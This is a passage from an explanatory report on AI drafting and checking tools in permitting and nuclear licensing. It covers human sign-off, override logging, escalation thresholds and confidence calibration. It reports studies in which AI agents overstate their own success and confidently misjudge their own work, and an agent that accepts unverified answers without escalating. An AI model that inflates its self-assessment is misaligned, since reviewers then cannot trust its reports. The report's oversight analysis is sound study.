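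The test was a fair measure of the tool because the reviewers decided before they saw the AI's answers. For the same reason, it provides little evidence of how well they would catch the tool's mistakes if they saw its answers first, as a reviewer in Denver could.

Seattle also came closer than the other offices to publishing an override rate. Reviewers gave feedback on 86 checks, or 6.8 percent, and the city took their silence on the other 1,176 as agreement. But an agreement rate of 91.7 percent implies about 105 disagreements. If both figures cover the same checks, reviewers let at least 19 disagreements pass without comment. These reviewers were testing the tool to find its errors. Silence is probably an even less reliable sign of agreement in ordinary work, when a queue is waiting.

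The city recommended a larger pilot for completeness checks only. It considered the compliance checks accurate but was unsure how much of the code it could turn into fixed rules, and it worried that applicants would expect too much from a pass.

### Tools that draft

Drafting tools change the reviewer's job more, because reviewers start from conclusions they didn't reach themselves. PermitAI, a set of tools from the Energy Department's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, is the broadest federal example. According to the lab's *PermitAI*, the tools can sort public comments, draft parts of environmental reviews with citations, check citations against current regulations and suggest categorical exclusions that might apply.

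The laboratory says these tools support expert review and do not replace it. But it offers them as modules for agencies to fit into their own workflows, so each agency has to decide where to require sign-off. For the warehouse, PermitAI would work whether the Corps had a biologist approve the section on wetlands and an engineer approve the one on drainage, or had one official sign the whole assessment at the end.

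*DraftNEPABench*, by Acharya, Lakha and colleagues, describes how the laboratory worked with OpenAI to test the quality of AI drafts. Nineteen experts who had worked on environmental impact statements prepared 102 drafting tasks from published statements. For each task, they wrote instructions, listed the reference documents and set grading criteria. Three AI agents then wrote five drafts for every task.

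Three language models graded all the drafts from 1 to 5. A 3 meant partially correct, with some omissions or unclear passages, and a 4 meant mostly correct with minor omissions. Experts also graded drafts for 25 of the tasks, but they saw only each agent's highest-scoring draft, as judged by the AI graders.

| Agent | Accuracy, AI graders | Clarity, AI graders | Overall, AI graders | Overall, experts (best drafts) |
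|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 3.47 | 4.54 | 3.75 | 4.10 |
| Codex CLI | 2.92 | 4.20 | 3.27 | 3.19 |
| Gemini CLI | 2.62 | 3.90 | 2.90 | 3.43 |

All three agents scored more than a full point higher for clarity than for accuracy. This is the most worrying result for a person who has to sign, because a reviewer who judges a draft by how well it reads will overrate it.

The experts found data in the wrong place, vague or wrong geographic details, inaccurate citations and stock phrases that could describe any project. Some Codex drafts needed so much revision that writing the section without AI would have taken less effort. Claude Code's drafts were better organized, and experts judged several as good as or better than the published text, but they had occasional data errors and tended to be long.

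A section's difficulty was a poor guide to whether the agents would make errors in it. The experts rated each section by the effort a person would need to write it, and the agents scored about as well on the hardest sections as on the easiest, or better. The experts did observe that sections requiring more analysis and closer use of data tended to be less suited to the agents. Still, an agency that sends senior staff only the sections people find difficult might be sending them the wrong ones.

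The agents ran on 2025 models, and newer ones would probably score higher. But the experts had an advantage over reviewers in a permit office because they were grading sections of statements that agencies had already finished, mostly against criteria the experts had written themselves. The Corps reviewer has no published answer for the warehouse and must notice herself that a fact is missing.

The AI may not help her much with that, since OpenAI (2026) cautioned that models may not point out gaps or contradictions in the source documents unless told to. It also reported that the agents could save one to five hours per subsection, or up to about 15 percent of drafting time. That gain is modest, and the company reporting it had its own product in the test. OpenAI nevertheless expects average approval times for federal infrastructure to fall from months to weeks, which would take much more than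 faster drafting. In Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026), Acharya said the systems "still require human oversight."

Short drafts can matter as much as long ones. At Idaho National Laboratory, a developer took about a week and a half to build a tool that writes the project descriptions for categorical exclusions. The Environmental Policy Innovation Center regards this as administrative work, because writing a description does not involve a determination. But the official relies partly on the description to decide whether the exclusion applies. If it leaves out a stream crossing, that omission may lead her to approve the exclusion even if she makes no mistake herself.

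The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's main deployed tool leaves even less trace. SimplifAI, a chatbot launched in August 2025, answers employees' questions from the agency's documents. FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026) reported that it was one of only two deployed uses in the inventory, whose four entries bundled together many uses, most of them still pilots. An employee can use the chatbot's answer in a safety evaluation, and the supervisor who signs the evaluation may have no way to tell. The answer has no sign-off point of its own because the agency treats the tool as an aid to the employee, much like a search engine.

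### An error that a citation check would miss

In March 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced the results of a licensing trial with Everstar, a company that makes AI for nuclear engineering. Everstar's tool, Gordian, turned a preliminary safety analysis for a gas-cooled reactor into part of an application to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It produced 208 pages in a day, which the department said would typically take a team four to six weeks.

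An expert then checked the document. The department's announcement praised its "quality, rigor, and depth" and the tool's ability to identify missing information. But a department spokesperson told Nuclear News, for *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), that the expert had described the results as what one would expect of a "Revision 0 document," meaning a first version. The spokesperson added that the tool needed to get better at telling a reactor's safety limits from its operating ranges.

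Misstating what a correctly cited number means is a serious mistake. Suppose a reactor normally runs its coolant at up to 750 degrees and must never exceed 900. A draft that gives 900 as the top of the normal range would leave operators no margin for error. Both numbers are in the source documents, so checking that each figure has a valid citation would not catch the mistake. The reviewer would have to know that 900 is the absolute limit.

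The expert did find the problem, which is some evidence that human review works when a specialist has one document and a reason to look hard at it. But the one day covers only generating the text, and neither account includes the time the expert spent checking it. The department could produce 208 pages a day before it could check them at that rate, and it now plans to build a tool for recording and resolving discrepancies, a confidence grade, and an AI agent to review the drafts.

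### A full design for nuclear licensing

When an application leaves out something important, the commission's staff send the applicant a formal request for additional information. NuScale, which makes small reactors, received more than 4,000 such questions about one design. Each round typically takes 60 to 90 days, because the request passes through several layers of management before the applicant can answer it.

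*Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the commission and the applicant each run AI agents that question each other directly. Its Regulatory Context Protocol, developed at Argonne and Idaho national laboratories, sets the rules for these exchanges and determines when a person must approve something.

Each message must have one of a fixed set of types. An "information-request" asks for technical data and has little legal weight, while a "rai-notification" issues a formal request and starts the applicant's deadline. Software can read the type label, so the system can determine whether a message needs approval without interpreting its text.

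A neutral host copies every message into a permanent log, which serves as the official record of the case. The sender signs each entry, and any later change would be detectable because the entry would no longer match its digital fingerprint. Agents must cite a source for every binding technical claim, and if they cannot, a person must write that entry. This rule is included because a permanent log also preserves errors, including claims that an agent has hallucinated.

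A task that needs sign-off stops in a state called "auth-required." For example, when the commission's agent has drafted a formal request about a missing test report, it sends the responsible official a summary of the proposed action. The system will not issue the request until she approves it with a cryptographic signature, a code that only her private key can produce. If she rejects the draft, the task ends as "failed" and her reasons are recorded. The agency must also get a signature before it releases its safety evaluation, and the applicant must get one before it submits an application.

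This is a much better gate than an ordinary approval button. Nobody can skip it or change the document afterward unnoticed, and the agency can learn from the reasons for rejections. Officials may also read the log and intervene at any time. But the signature proves only that someone with the official's key approved this document. The official may have read only the summary, which the same agent wrote.

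### Where the protocol needs no signature

The protocol's larger weakness is in the exchanges that never reach the gate. The researchers demonstrated the protocol with a mock review of software that detects faults in a sodium purification system. The commission's agent asked how often the software would raise false alarms or miss faults. The applicant's agent gave a target of 1 percent for each. After a follow-up question, it reported slightly better results from 10,000 simulated runs and mentioned that a validation report was available. The commission's agent closed the matter without asking for the report, less than two minutes after the exchange began.

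In a second exchange about the same application, the applicant's agent disclosed that formal test reports for the software's models were incomplete and that the preliminary results had not been through independent quality review. The commission's agent drafted a formal request and correctly stopped for approval. The disclosure also casts some doubt on the simulation results the commission's agent had accepted in the first exchange. No one had to sign off when the agent accepted those results, and the demonstration did not show the agent reconsidering them.

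An official therefore has to approve formal questions, but not the agent's decision that an answer is good enough. If the agent wrongly accepts an answer, she gets no draft to reject, and the answer joins the record she will later rely on when she signs the safety evaluation. By then, she might have to search thousands of exchanges to find the answer.

Dave and colleagues see the informal exchanges as an advantage because they free staff for harder questions and the log captures all of them. That argument is reasonable for questions such as which edition of a standard the applicant used. But they also suggest evaluating these systems by the share of exchanges they resolve without escalation, and an agent that accepted every answer would get a perfect score on that measure.

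The researchers may also overestimate how many questions are simple. They used a language model to classify 1,236 commission documents and found that 95 percent had no "blocking issue," such as a wait for data from a vendor, so they infer that a substantial fraction of formal requests are only clarifications. But a question can be very hard without requiring a wait for anyone. In their own cost model, only 12 percent of requests are routine, while 64 percent are complex or novel.

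### What the projected savings assume

The researchers estimate that a full review now costs $89 million and takes 42 months, and that the protocol would cut this to between $21 million and $44 million and about 15 months. To get the cost, they estimate how many hours of human work each request takes today and how much of that work AI would displace:

remaining hours = current hours × (1 − share displaced)

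Novel requests take 240 hours each in this model, and by the researchers' definition a human specialist must review each one. Yet the researchers assume that AI would displace 40 percent of the work in their conservative scenario, 55 percent in the moderate one and 65 percent in the optimistic one, leaving 144, 108 or 84 hours. The percentages are their own estimates, which they compare with studies of AI in consulting, programming and other office work.

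These hours include the applicant's work as well as the commission's, so some of the savings could come from faster drafting without any loss of scrutiny. But in the model, passing documents between the two organizations accounts for only 20 percent of the hours on novel requests. Even if the protocol eliminated all of those hours, the remaining savings, another 20 to 45 percent of the total, would have to come from technical work. The cost calculation does not set a minimum number of hours for the specialist's review.

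The schedule allows at least seven days for reviewing a novel draft. It also assumes that specialists can together review three of these drafts a day, which would clear 252 drafts in 84 days. At half that rate, the queue would take 168 days and the whole review nearly 18 months. Executive Order 14300 sets an 18-month limit for new reactors, so there would be almost no time left for other delays.

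In another of the paper's scenarios, each side uses AI but people still handle the exchanges between them. Costs would fall only to between $54 million and $74 million, and the review would take 21 months. Most of the protocol's advantage therefore comes from taking people out of the exchanges, which also creates the gap in oversight. The commission could close the gap by requiring a person to sign whenever an agent accepts an answer on a safety question, but it would give up some of the savings.

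### Plenty of figures on speed

Permit offices and their suppliers publish many figures on speed, and the most impressive ones tend to have the least evidence to support them. Writing about Los Angeles County, the Environmental Policy Innovation Center reported that municipalities using eCheck had 55 percent fewer review cycles and 81 percent fewer resubmissions, but it cites the website of Archistar, which sells the product. In Honolulu, which also uses CivCheck, permitting time fell from 73 days to 32.5, according to city officials and the vendor in Missoula Current's *Some cities turn to AI to speed housing permitting*.

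Virginia's average processing time fell from 339 days to about 115 before the AI tool was introduced, because of other improvements. Basia Sall, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's chief data officer, said in June 2026 that AI was shortening licensing reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). As with the commission's earlier figures, other changes may explain part of the improvement.

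Seattle's savings are projections, and they vary by source. The city estimated that screening by CivCheck, as configured for the test, would cut the median intake time from 54.5 days to 29. If the tool could perform every intake check, the time would fall to 8 days, a saving of about 46. Both estimates assume that applicants fix every problem the tool finds. In *How Seattle is Using AI to Address the Root Cause*, CivCheck's owner, Clariti, advertises a projected saving of 81 days per permit at intake.

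In 2025, the Seattle mayor's office predicted that AI could cut housing review cycles by at least half, according to GeekWire's *Seattle to deploy AI to speed up housing and small business permit*. The city later estimated a cut of 9 to 27 percent for the detailed review of plans, which takes much longer than intake.

None of these accounts gives a detection rate for human reviewers or an override rate from a system in regular use. Seattle's figures come closest, but they measure how often the tool was wrong in a test where reviewers did not rely on it.

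Such figures would be most useful in Denver. The city's planning department cut 59 budgeted positions for 2026, nearly a fifth of the total, PYMNTS reported. The city has also promised to decide on permits within 180 days or refund up to $10,000 in fees. Its five-year contract for CivCheck is worth $4.6 million. Only about 30 percent of reviews now end in approval in the first round, according to Route Fifty, and the city wants to raise this to at least 80 percent.

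The city plans to judge the tool by that approval rate and by the number of review cycles each application needs. The tool is meant to improve both numbers through better applications, but a reviewer could also improve them by signing everything the AI had passed. That would help the city reach its target and avoid refunds, and neither measure would show that she had stopped checking.

The Environmental Policy Innovation Center advises agencies to log what the AI recommended, what the reviewer decided and when. With such a log, Denver could see how often its reviewers disagree with the AI. To learn how many errors the reviewers miss, the city would also have to pay someone to recheck plans they had approved.

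## Recording overrides and setting escalation thresholds

If the Corps logged only the AI's recommendation and the reviewer's decision, its records would show that she changed the warehouse permit, but not why or whether she was right. To learn that, it needs override capture, the structured recording of what each override changed, who made it and why. It needs most of the same details for the drafts that reviewers approve, because most of the errors they miss will be in those drafts.

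### What a useful record holds

A full record of the warehouse reviewer's override, which moved the wetland restoration away from the upstream site, might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Draft as shown | The permit conditions on her screen, the version of the AI system and any confidence score she saw |
| Evidence opened | The wetland survey and an old inspection report on the upstream site, but not the drainage study |
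| Time spent | 35 minutes, including 12 on the inspection report |
| Change | Condition 4 now requires a different restoration site |
| Reason | Code: "evidence missing from draft." Text: "Restoration on this parcel failed after two dry summers." |
| Final outcome | No appeal; the new site passes inspection after three years |

The agency has to save the draft exactly as the reviewer saw it, because the software may produce different text when rerun. The reason code lets the agency count how often the AI overlooks evidence, and the free text records what it missed in each case.

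Records of which documents a reviewer opened and how long they spent on a file are weak evidence that they reviewed it well. A survey can be open while nobody is reading it, and an experienced biologist may need four minutes for one that takes a newcomer an hour. These records are better evidence that a review did not happen. For example, a reviewer who signs a 200-page assessment after 90 seconds, without opening the survey, has not checked it.

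Evidence that a permit decision was wrong arrives late and unevenly. A restored wetland can take years to fail, and perhaps nobody will inspect it. An agency that learned about mistakes only from complaints would hear about far more wrongful refusals than wrongful approvals.

Overrides can also go unrecorded. A reviewer might close the AI's draft and write her own condition in a word processor. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026), a paper on measuring how organizations use AI, warns that working systems often don't link a later human action to the earlier AI output. The log would then show that a permit was issued, but not whether she had accepted the draft or ignored it.

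### Why edits, rejections and questions need separate counts

Suppose a reviewer handles 100 drafts. She rewords 30 without changing their effect, changes a condition in four, rejects one, and asks the applicant for more information in five. Her override rate is 5 percent if the agency counts only changed conditions and rejections, 35 percent if it also counts rewording, and 40 percent if it adds requests for information. Only the 5 percent rate is much use for measuring errors that matter to the determination.

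Requests for more information are the hardest to classify. If a reviewer asks for a missing soil test after the AI drafted an approval, the draft was wrong. If the AI had already flagged the missing test, the reviewer was acting on that flag. The agency should also record the direction of each override. A reviewer who changes ten refusals to approvals, but no approvals to refusals, may be correcting an overcautious system or giving in to applicants.

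If the approval screen requires a reason only when the reviewer disagrees, agreeing is easier. If she has 40 minutes for each draft, a ten-minute explanation would take a quarter of that time. She would probably still write it for a draft that was plainly wrong. The extra work is more likely to deter her when she only suspects a problem, which is also when a closer look would help most.

A similar concern has come up in Britain, where the Home Office uses a tool called IPIC to recommend immigration cases for action. The Home Office told the ICO, the country's information regulator, that staff can accept or reject each recommendation, that it encourages them to reject inappropriate ones, and that it sets no targets for either. But lawyers quoted by Privacy International, a campaign group that has filed a complaint about the tool, said officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving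 reasons. Both accounts can be true, but an outsider can't tell whether officials thought about a recommendation before accepting it if they give no reasons.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring reviewers to document a reason when they agree as well as when they disagree. The advice is sensible, but the paper offers no experimental proof that the rule improves decisions, and reviewers could satisfy the rule with a stock phrase. A short note naming one fact that the reviewer checked outside the draft, and what she found, would be harder to fake.

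### Why an override rate proves little

Override rates are popular because they are easy to compute. According to *Adoption Telemetry*, researchers on organizational behavior have settled on the override rate, together with the accuracy of the overrides, as core signs of well-judged trust in AI. But the rate mixes the quality of the drafts with the quality of the review:

override rate = (draft error rate × detection rate) + needless changes to correct drafts

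Here the needless changes are a share of all drafts. Three offices that each override 20 of 1,000 drafts, or 2 percent, could be in very different positions:

| Office | Wrong drafts | Errors caught | Needless changes | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 100 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| C | 100 | 5 | 15 | 95 |

In Office A, 2 percent of drafts contain errors, and reviewers catch all of them. In Office B, 10 percent contain errors and reviewers catch one-fifth of them, so both offices override 2 percent of drafts. Checking whether overrides were correct would show that most of Office C's were needless, but it would not separate A from B, because every override in both offices was correct. The agency can tell A from B only by rechecking a sample of the drafts that reviewers approved.

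A fall in the override rate after a software update is just as ambiguous, and a high rate is not necessarily a good sign. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes this point about correction rates and recommends reading individual cases alongside them.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes error detection as identifying inadequate behavior by the system and then deciding whether to override it, so the detection rate depends on both steps. If reviewers notice 60 percent of wrong drafts but act on only half of those, the detection rate is 30 percent. More training might help reviewers notice errors, but it won't help much if they already notice them and stay quiet because of a deadline. An agency could learn which problem it has by letting reviewers record a doubt even when they sign.

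### When a case is worth a full review

An escalation threshold should depend on how likely an error is and how much harm it would do. Suppose a full review by a specialist costs $400. If the agency skips it, the expected loss is the probability of an error times the harm it would cause. The review is therefore worth its cost when

probability of error × harm of an error > cost of the review

Dividing both sides by the harm gives the threshold:

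probability of error > cost of the review ÷ harm of an error

If a mistake on a permit would do $20,000 of harm, the threshold is $400 ÷ $20,000, or 2 percent. A draft with a 5 percent chance of being wrong has an expected loss of $1,000 and should go to the specialist. A draft with a 1 percent chance has an expected loss of $200 and can stay in routine review. If a mistake would do $400,000 of harm, the threshold falls to 0.1 percent.

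This calculation assumes that the specialist catches every error. If she catches only half, the review prevents half as much harm and the thresholds double, to 4 percent and 0.2 percent. The relevant probability is the chance that an error would survive routine review, which is lower than the draft error rate if the routine reviewer catches any errors. The estimate of harm should include the harm from wrongly refusing a sound project.

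People will disagree about the dollar value of a marsh, but an agency that doesn't choose one still implicitly weighs the cost of an error against the cost of a review when it sets an escalation threshold. A 2 percent threshold implies that an error costs 50 times as much as a review.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, used that same 50-to-1 ratio to test software that selects which actions by an AI coding agent need human approval. The penalty was 50 points for letting through an action that should have been blocked and 1 point for stopping a safe one. On 125 actions, many of them chosen to be difficult, the policy with the lowest total penalty sent almost everything to a person. The software's risk scores did not separate safe actions from dangerous ones well enough for a more selective policy to do better. Turan chose the ratio, and with a lower one the best policy would have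 sent fewer actions to people.

The 0.1 percent threshold is also hard to verify. To be 95 percent confident that the error rate for a class of drafts is below 0.1 percent, an agency would have to check about 3,000 of them and find no errors. For a 2 percent threshold, about 150 would be enough. Many offices will never see 3,000 similar permits of the kind that could do $400,000 of harm, so they cannot show that any score is reliable enough to exempt such a permit from full review.

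### Whether a model's confidence can supply the probability

The easiest way to estimate the probability of an error is to have the AI rate its confidence in each draft. If it rates a draft at 98 percent, the agency could treat the chance of error as 2 percent. That works only if the ratings are calibrated, meaning that about 98 percent of drafts rated 98 percent are correct.

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested this on a task that resembles reading a permit file. Six leading models each answered 41 questions three times, using a folder of invented financial documents that mixed the evidence with irrelevant files. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence score of 90 or more. Its confidence in those answers averaged 98.4 percent, but only 81.4 percent of them were correct.

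For permits where an error would cause $20,000 in harm, that confidence score implies an expected loss of $320, too little to justify the $400 review, but the actual error rate implies a loss of $3,720. The gap was smaller for Anthropic's Fable 5, which averaged 93.5 percent confidence and 88.9 percent accuracy in the same band. The exact gaps are uncertain because the test was small and its grader marked some correct answers wrong for their wording. A provisional regrading lowered the share of wrong answers with a confidence of at least 80 from 72 percent to about half.

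By contrast, *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that GPT-5.6-sol's average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy at spotting fake portraits. A model can evidently be well calibrated on portraits and badly overconfident on buried documents, so good calibration on one task is weak evidence that it will be well calibrated on permits.

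The most common measures of calibration are the Brier score and the expected calibration error. The Brier score is the average of (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong draft with 98 percent confidence adds 0.96 before averaging, while a correct draft with the same confidence adds only 0.0004, so confident mistakes raise the Brier score sharply. The expected calibration error groups answers into bands of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, giving more weight to bands with more answers.

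ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions. Someone who guessed at random among four options, and honestly reported 25 percent confidence each time, would have an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the models did worse than that. The best scored about 0.103, much the same as the single human tester's 0.105. Obscure quiz questions are a long way from wetland surveys, and newer models have come out since, but an agency clearly can't assume that a capable model is also well calibrated.

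### Errors the model does not recognize

An agency that uses scores to decide which drafts to escalate needs them to be calibrated and to be lower for wrong drafts than for right ones. Suppose 5 percent of drafts are wrong and the system gives every draft a score of 95 percent. Those scores are calibrated on average, but the agency can't use them to choose which drafts to review.

Confidence scores often fail to flag errors because the score comes from the same reading of the file that produced the error. The AI drafting the warehouse permit has no basis for lowering its score over the upstream site if it never found the old inspection report. A model's stated confidence is also just generated text, as *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues. The model has learned how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often they are right.

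In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents review another agent's finished work on 100 difficult software repairs, with the same underlying model as worker and reviewer. Reviewers running on GPT-5.2-Codex predicted that 73 percent of the repairs would succeed, but only 35 percent did. They were also little better than chance at scoring successful repairs above failed ones. For one repair that failed, an agent that had read only the task estimated a 45 percent chance of success and correctly named the main risk, while an agent that saw the finished repair estimated 82 percent.

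Telling the reviewing agents to look for bugs reduced their overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. But GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence scores fell by about the same amount for successful and failed repairs, so a permit office that did this would escalate more cases without choosing them any better. The other two models' scores fell more for failed repairs than for successful ones, although with 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

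Newer models have the same problem to some degree. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, had GPT-6-sol check 9,852 texts for five kinds of error, such as claims that the source does not support. The model was at least 90 percent confident in 88 percent of its judgments, and those judgments included 69 percent of its mistakes. An agency that sent only judgments below 90 percent confidence to people would have them review 12 percent of the judgments and see 31 percent of the mistakes. This is better than picking judgments at random, but it would leave most of the mistakes in routine review.

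Confidence scores were more useful when Liu and colleagues used them to choose which judgments needed a second opinion. Their best small model passed its least confident judgments to other small models, which raised accuracy by 1.9 to 3.3 percentage points on three kinds of error but did little or nothing for contradictions within a text and failures to follow instructions. A second opinion from another company's model is not fully independent. In Sánchez's test, models from different companies tended to fail on the same questions, though the regrading weakened this pattern.

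### Setting a threshold from the agency's own cases

A confidence threshold does not carry over from one system to another. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026), one model averaged 98 percent confidence and was right 79 percent of the time, while another averaged 66 percent and was right 76 percent of the time. A rule to escalate anything below 90 percent confidence would catch little of the first model's output and much of the second's. Subtracting a fixed amount from every score would not solve this, since some models are underconfident. *AgentTime* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 overrated its software work by about 20 points on average, while its successor, Opus 5, usually underrated its own by more than 10.

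An agency can still use the scores if it measures how often drafts with a given score are wrong for its own permits. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) proposes using confidence only to sort outputs into groups, and checking a sample from each group to estimate its accuracy. If 6 percent of the sampled wetland drafts with scores above 95 are wrong, the agency should use 6 percent as the error rate in the cost rule, regardless of the model's scores. It would have to repeat the check after a model update. Each permit type probably needs its own sample too, because Liu and colleagues found that the dataset explained 58 percent of the variation in overconfidence among the small models they tested, while the choice of model explained only 15 percent.

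Better signals than stated confidence may eventually become available. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) used activity inside the model to predict whether agents would succeed, and their predictions were more accurate than those from methods that use only the model's output. But they worked with small open models, and companies that sell the leading models often don't give customers access to this internal data.

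Researchers working on "learning to defer" try to set the whole escalation rule from data. The field grew out of 1957 work on classifiers that could decline to answer. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) explains that the standard version hands a case to a human expert whenever she is at least as likely as the model to be right. This requires an estimate of her accuracy, which most methods assume never changes. But the paper cites a study in which 197 radiologists' ability to recognize healthy mammograms fell from about 83 percent in the early morning to 72 percent in the late morning.

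One proposed system tracks an expert's recent record and sends her fewer cases when her accuracy drops. In tests with simulated experts, it beat standard methods on images, chest X-rays and hate speech. A permit office could not copy this directly, because an official has to sign even when she is tired, but it could give difficult files to someone else or hold them until morning. The office would also need to find out soon after each decision whether it was right, and for many permits that takes years.

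*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule close to the cost rule above and counts the extra waiting each review causes as part of its cost. The threshold therefore rises with the backlog, and when the queue is full, the system accepts every AI answer. The system must learn from completed reviews how accurate the AI is at each confidence level.

The system learns nothing from an answer accepted without review, because nobody checks whether it was right. After a few high-scoring answers happen to be correct, the system could treat all such answers as safe, stop sending them for review and never collect the data that would reveal the mistake. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by having the system use the lowest accuracy that fits the evidence so far, which keeps cases going to experts until there is enough data. But they assume that the experts are always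 right. If a permit reviewer signed a wrong draft after a quick look, the system would count the draft as correct and send her fewer like it.

### Triggers that do not depend on the model

Because a confidence score cannot flag an error the model misses, an agency also needs fixed triggers that send a case to fuller review whatever the score. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a similar arrangement for AI agents. Fixed rules block some actions and allow others, and the rest go to a person. They sort actions by how much damage a mistake would do and whether it could be undone.

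Four triggers based on the cost rule seem useful for permits. A protected site raises the harm of an error. A novel industrial process makes the probability of an error hard to estimate, since the agency has few past cases to check and models' confidence estimates tend to be less reliable on unfamiliar material. An objection from a wildlife agency or a neighbor may contain facts missing from the file. Conflicting data, such as a survey showing 2 acres of wetland and a site plan showing 1.4, mean at least one document is wrong.

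The triggers should use information that the AI did not produce. If the system misreads the warehouse's location and then checks that wrong location against a map of protected areas, it will miss the protected site. The agency should take the coordinates from the application form and check them against the map separately.

The wording should be just as concrete. Turan had a language model label the 125 coding actions while playing three different reviewers, and the pragmatic one called 87 safe while the cautious one called only 45 safe. People may not disagree in the same way, but "any fill within 500 feet of a mapped salmon stream" leaves much less room for argument than "high-risk project." Broad triggers can also backfire by overwhelming the specialists. In a simulation that assumed reviewers tire after 25 cases, Turan found that 57 percent of dangerous actions got through when the software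 escalated everything, compared with 42 percent when it escalated about two-thirds.

Fixed triggers also miss mistakes in cases that look ordinary. None of these four triggers would have flagged the failed restoration upstream unless a neighbor had objected or the old inspection report had been in the file. The reviewer caught it because she remembered the site. If the Corps records her reason, it can add a trigger for any plan to restore land where an earlier restoration failed, so the next reviewer won't have to rely on memory.

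## What rising volume does to review time and missed errors

If the reviewer had been too rushed to notice which site the plan named, remembering the failed restoration would not have helped her. The time she has for each file depends on how many cases the office receives and how many people share them.

In a hypothetical office, six reviewers each have 1,500 hours a year for casework, or 9,000 hours in total. All the numbers in this example are assumptions, chosen to be easy to follow. Before AI, each determination takes 10 hours to draft and 2 to check, so the office finishes 750 cases a year. If an AI system writes the drafts and reviewers still check each one for 2 hours, the same six people can finish 4,500 cases a year.

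| Who drafts | Reviewers | Cases a year | Time to check each case |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6 | 750 | 2 hours, after 10 hours of drafting |
| AI | 6 | 750 | 12 hours |
| AI | 6 | 4,500 | 2 hours |
| AI | 6 | 9,000 | 1 hour |
| AI | 4 | 9,000 | 40 minutes |

The second row is the best case for AI drafting. If the caseload stays at 750 and nobody leaves, a reviewer has 12 hours to check each draft and could visit the wetland herself. But 750 checks of 2 hours each take only 1,500 hours, or one year of one person's work, so a budget office could conclude from the same figures that it no longer needs five of its reviewers.

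### From fewer minutes to more mistakes

Suppose 4 percent of the AI's drafts are wrong, and reviewers with 2 hours per case catch 80 percent of those. The number they miss is

missed errors = cases × draft error rate × (1 − detection rate)

With 4,500 cases, 180 drafts are wrong and reviewers miss 36 of them. If the caseload doubles to 9,000, 360 drafts are wrong. If the detection rate also falls from 80 to 50 percent because each case now gets only an hour, reviewers miss 180 of them, five times as many as before.

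If reviewers had still caught 80 percent of wrong drafts, they would have missed 72. They missed the other 108 because they were hurrying. To keep missed errors at 36, reviewers would have to catch 90 percent of wrong drafts in half the time. If they still caught only 50 percent, the draft error rate would have to fall from 4 percent to 0.8 percent.

The result depends heavily on the assumed fall in the share of errors caught, from 80 to 50 percent. The fall would be roughly that large if each hour of checking found the same share of the remaining errors. Reviewers who catch 80 percent in two hours would then catch about 55 percent in one hour, and would miss 161 errors in 9,000 cases. With four reviewers and 40 minutes per case, they would miss about 211. But an experienced reviewer might look first where errors are most likely. If the six reviewers caught 75 percent in an hour, they would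 miss only 90.

The office's override rate would not reveal the problem. If reviewers make no needless changes, the rate falls from 3.2 percent to 2 percent, which a manager could mistake for better drafts. Software teams have a similar problem. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that practitioners report large volumes of AI-written code subject to human approval, but that the volume does not show how thorough the reviews were or whether they changed any decision.

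AI-written applications alone might not be enough to overwhelm this office. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a study of more than two million preprints, in which researchers who adopted language models increased their output by 24 to 89 percent, depending on field and background. If applications rose by 89 percent, the office would receive about 1,420 a year, and six reviewers working from AI drafts would have more than six hours per application. The office would run short of time only if it also lost most of its staff, had a large backlog or faced a much bigger increase.

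The same paper argues that review becomes nominal when volume persistently exceeds capacity, under three conditions: reviewers or their organizations are held responsible for the errors found, review capacity grows slowly, and anyone can easily submit more material. The third condition fits permit applications poorly, since a company usually needs a site and a project before it applies, but it fits public comments much better.

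### What reviewers learned by drafting

The 2 hours of checking in the old process came after 10 hours of drafting. By then the reviewer had read the wetland survey, compared it with the site plan and perhaps called the applicant about a discrepancy. A reviewer who opens an AI draft has done none of this, so 2 hours may no longer be enough to catch 80 percent of the errors.

Suppose 3 of the 10 drafting hours went to reading the file. She would need 5 hours per case to understand the file as well as before and check the draft, so the office could handle 1,800 cases a year instead of 4,500. That is still more than twice as many as before AI, but an agency that promised 4,500 would have assumed that AI drafting saved the reading time as well as the writing time.

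Review before AI drafting also had a weakness, because reviewers were often checking their own work. A reviewer who didn't write the draft may notice a mistake that its author would miss, but only if she reads the evidence as well as the draft.

Any decline in reviewers' ability to catch errors could also take years to appear. Reviewers who spent a decade writing wetland permits know which surveyors are careless and which restorations failed. Their successors may only ever have checked drafts. If an agency measured error detection soon after introducing the AI, the results would reflect the experienced reviewers' skill and could miss a later decline.

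### Why waits grow before the office is full

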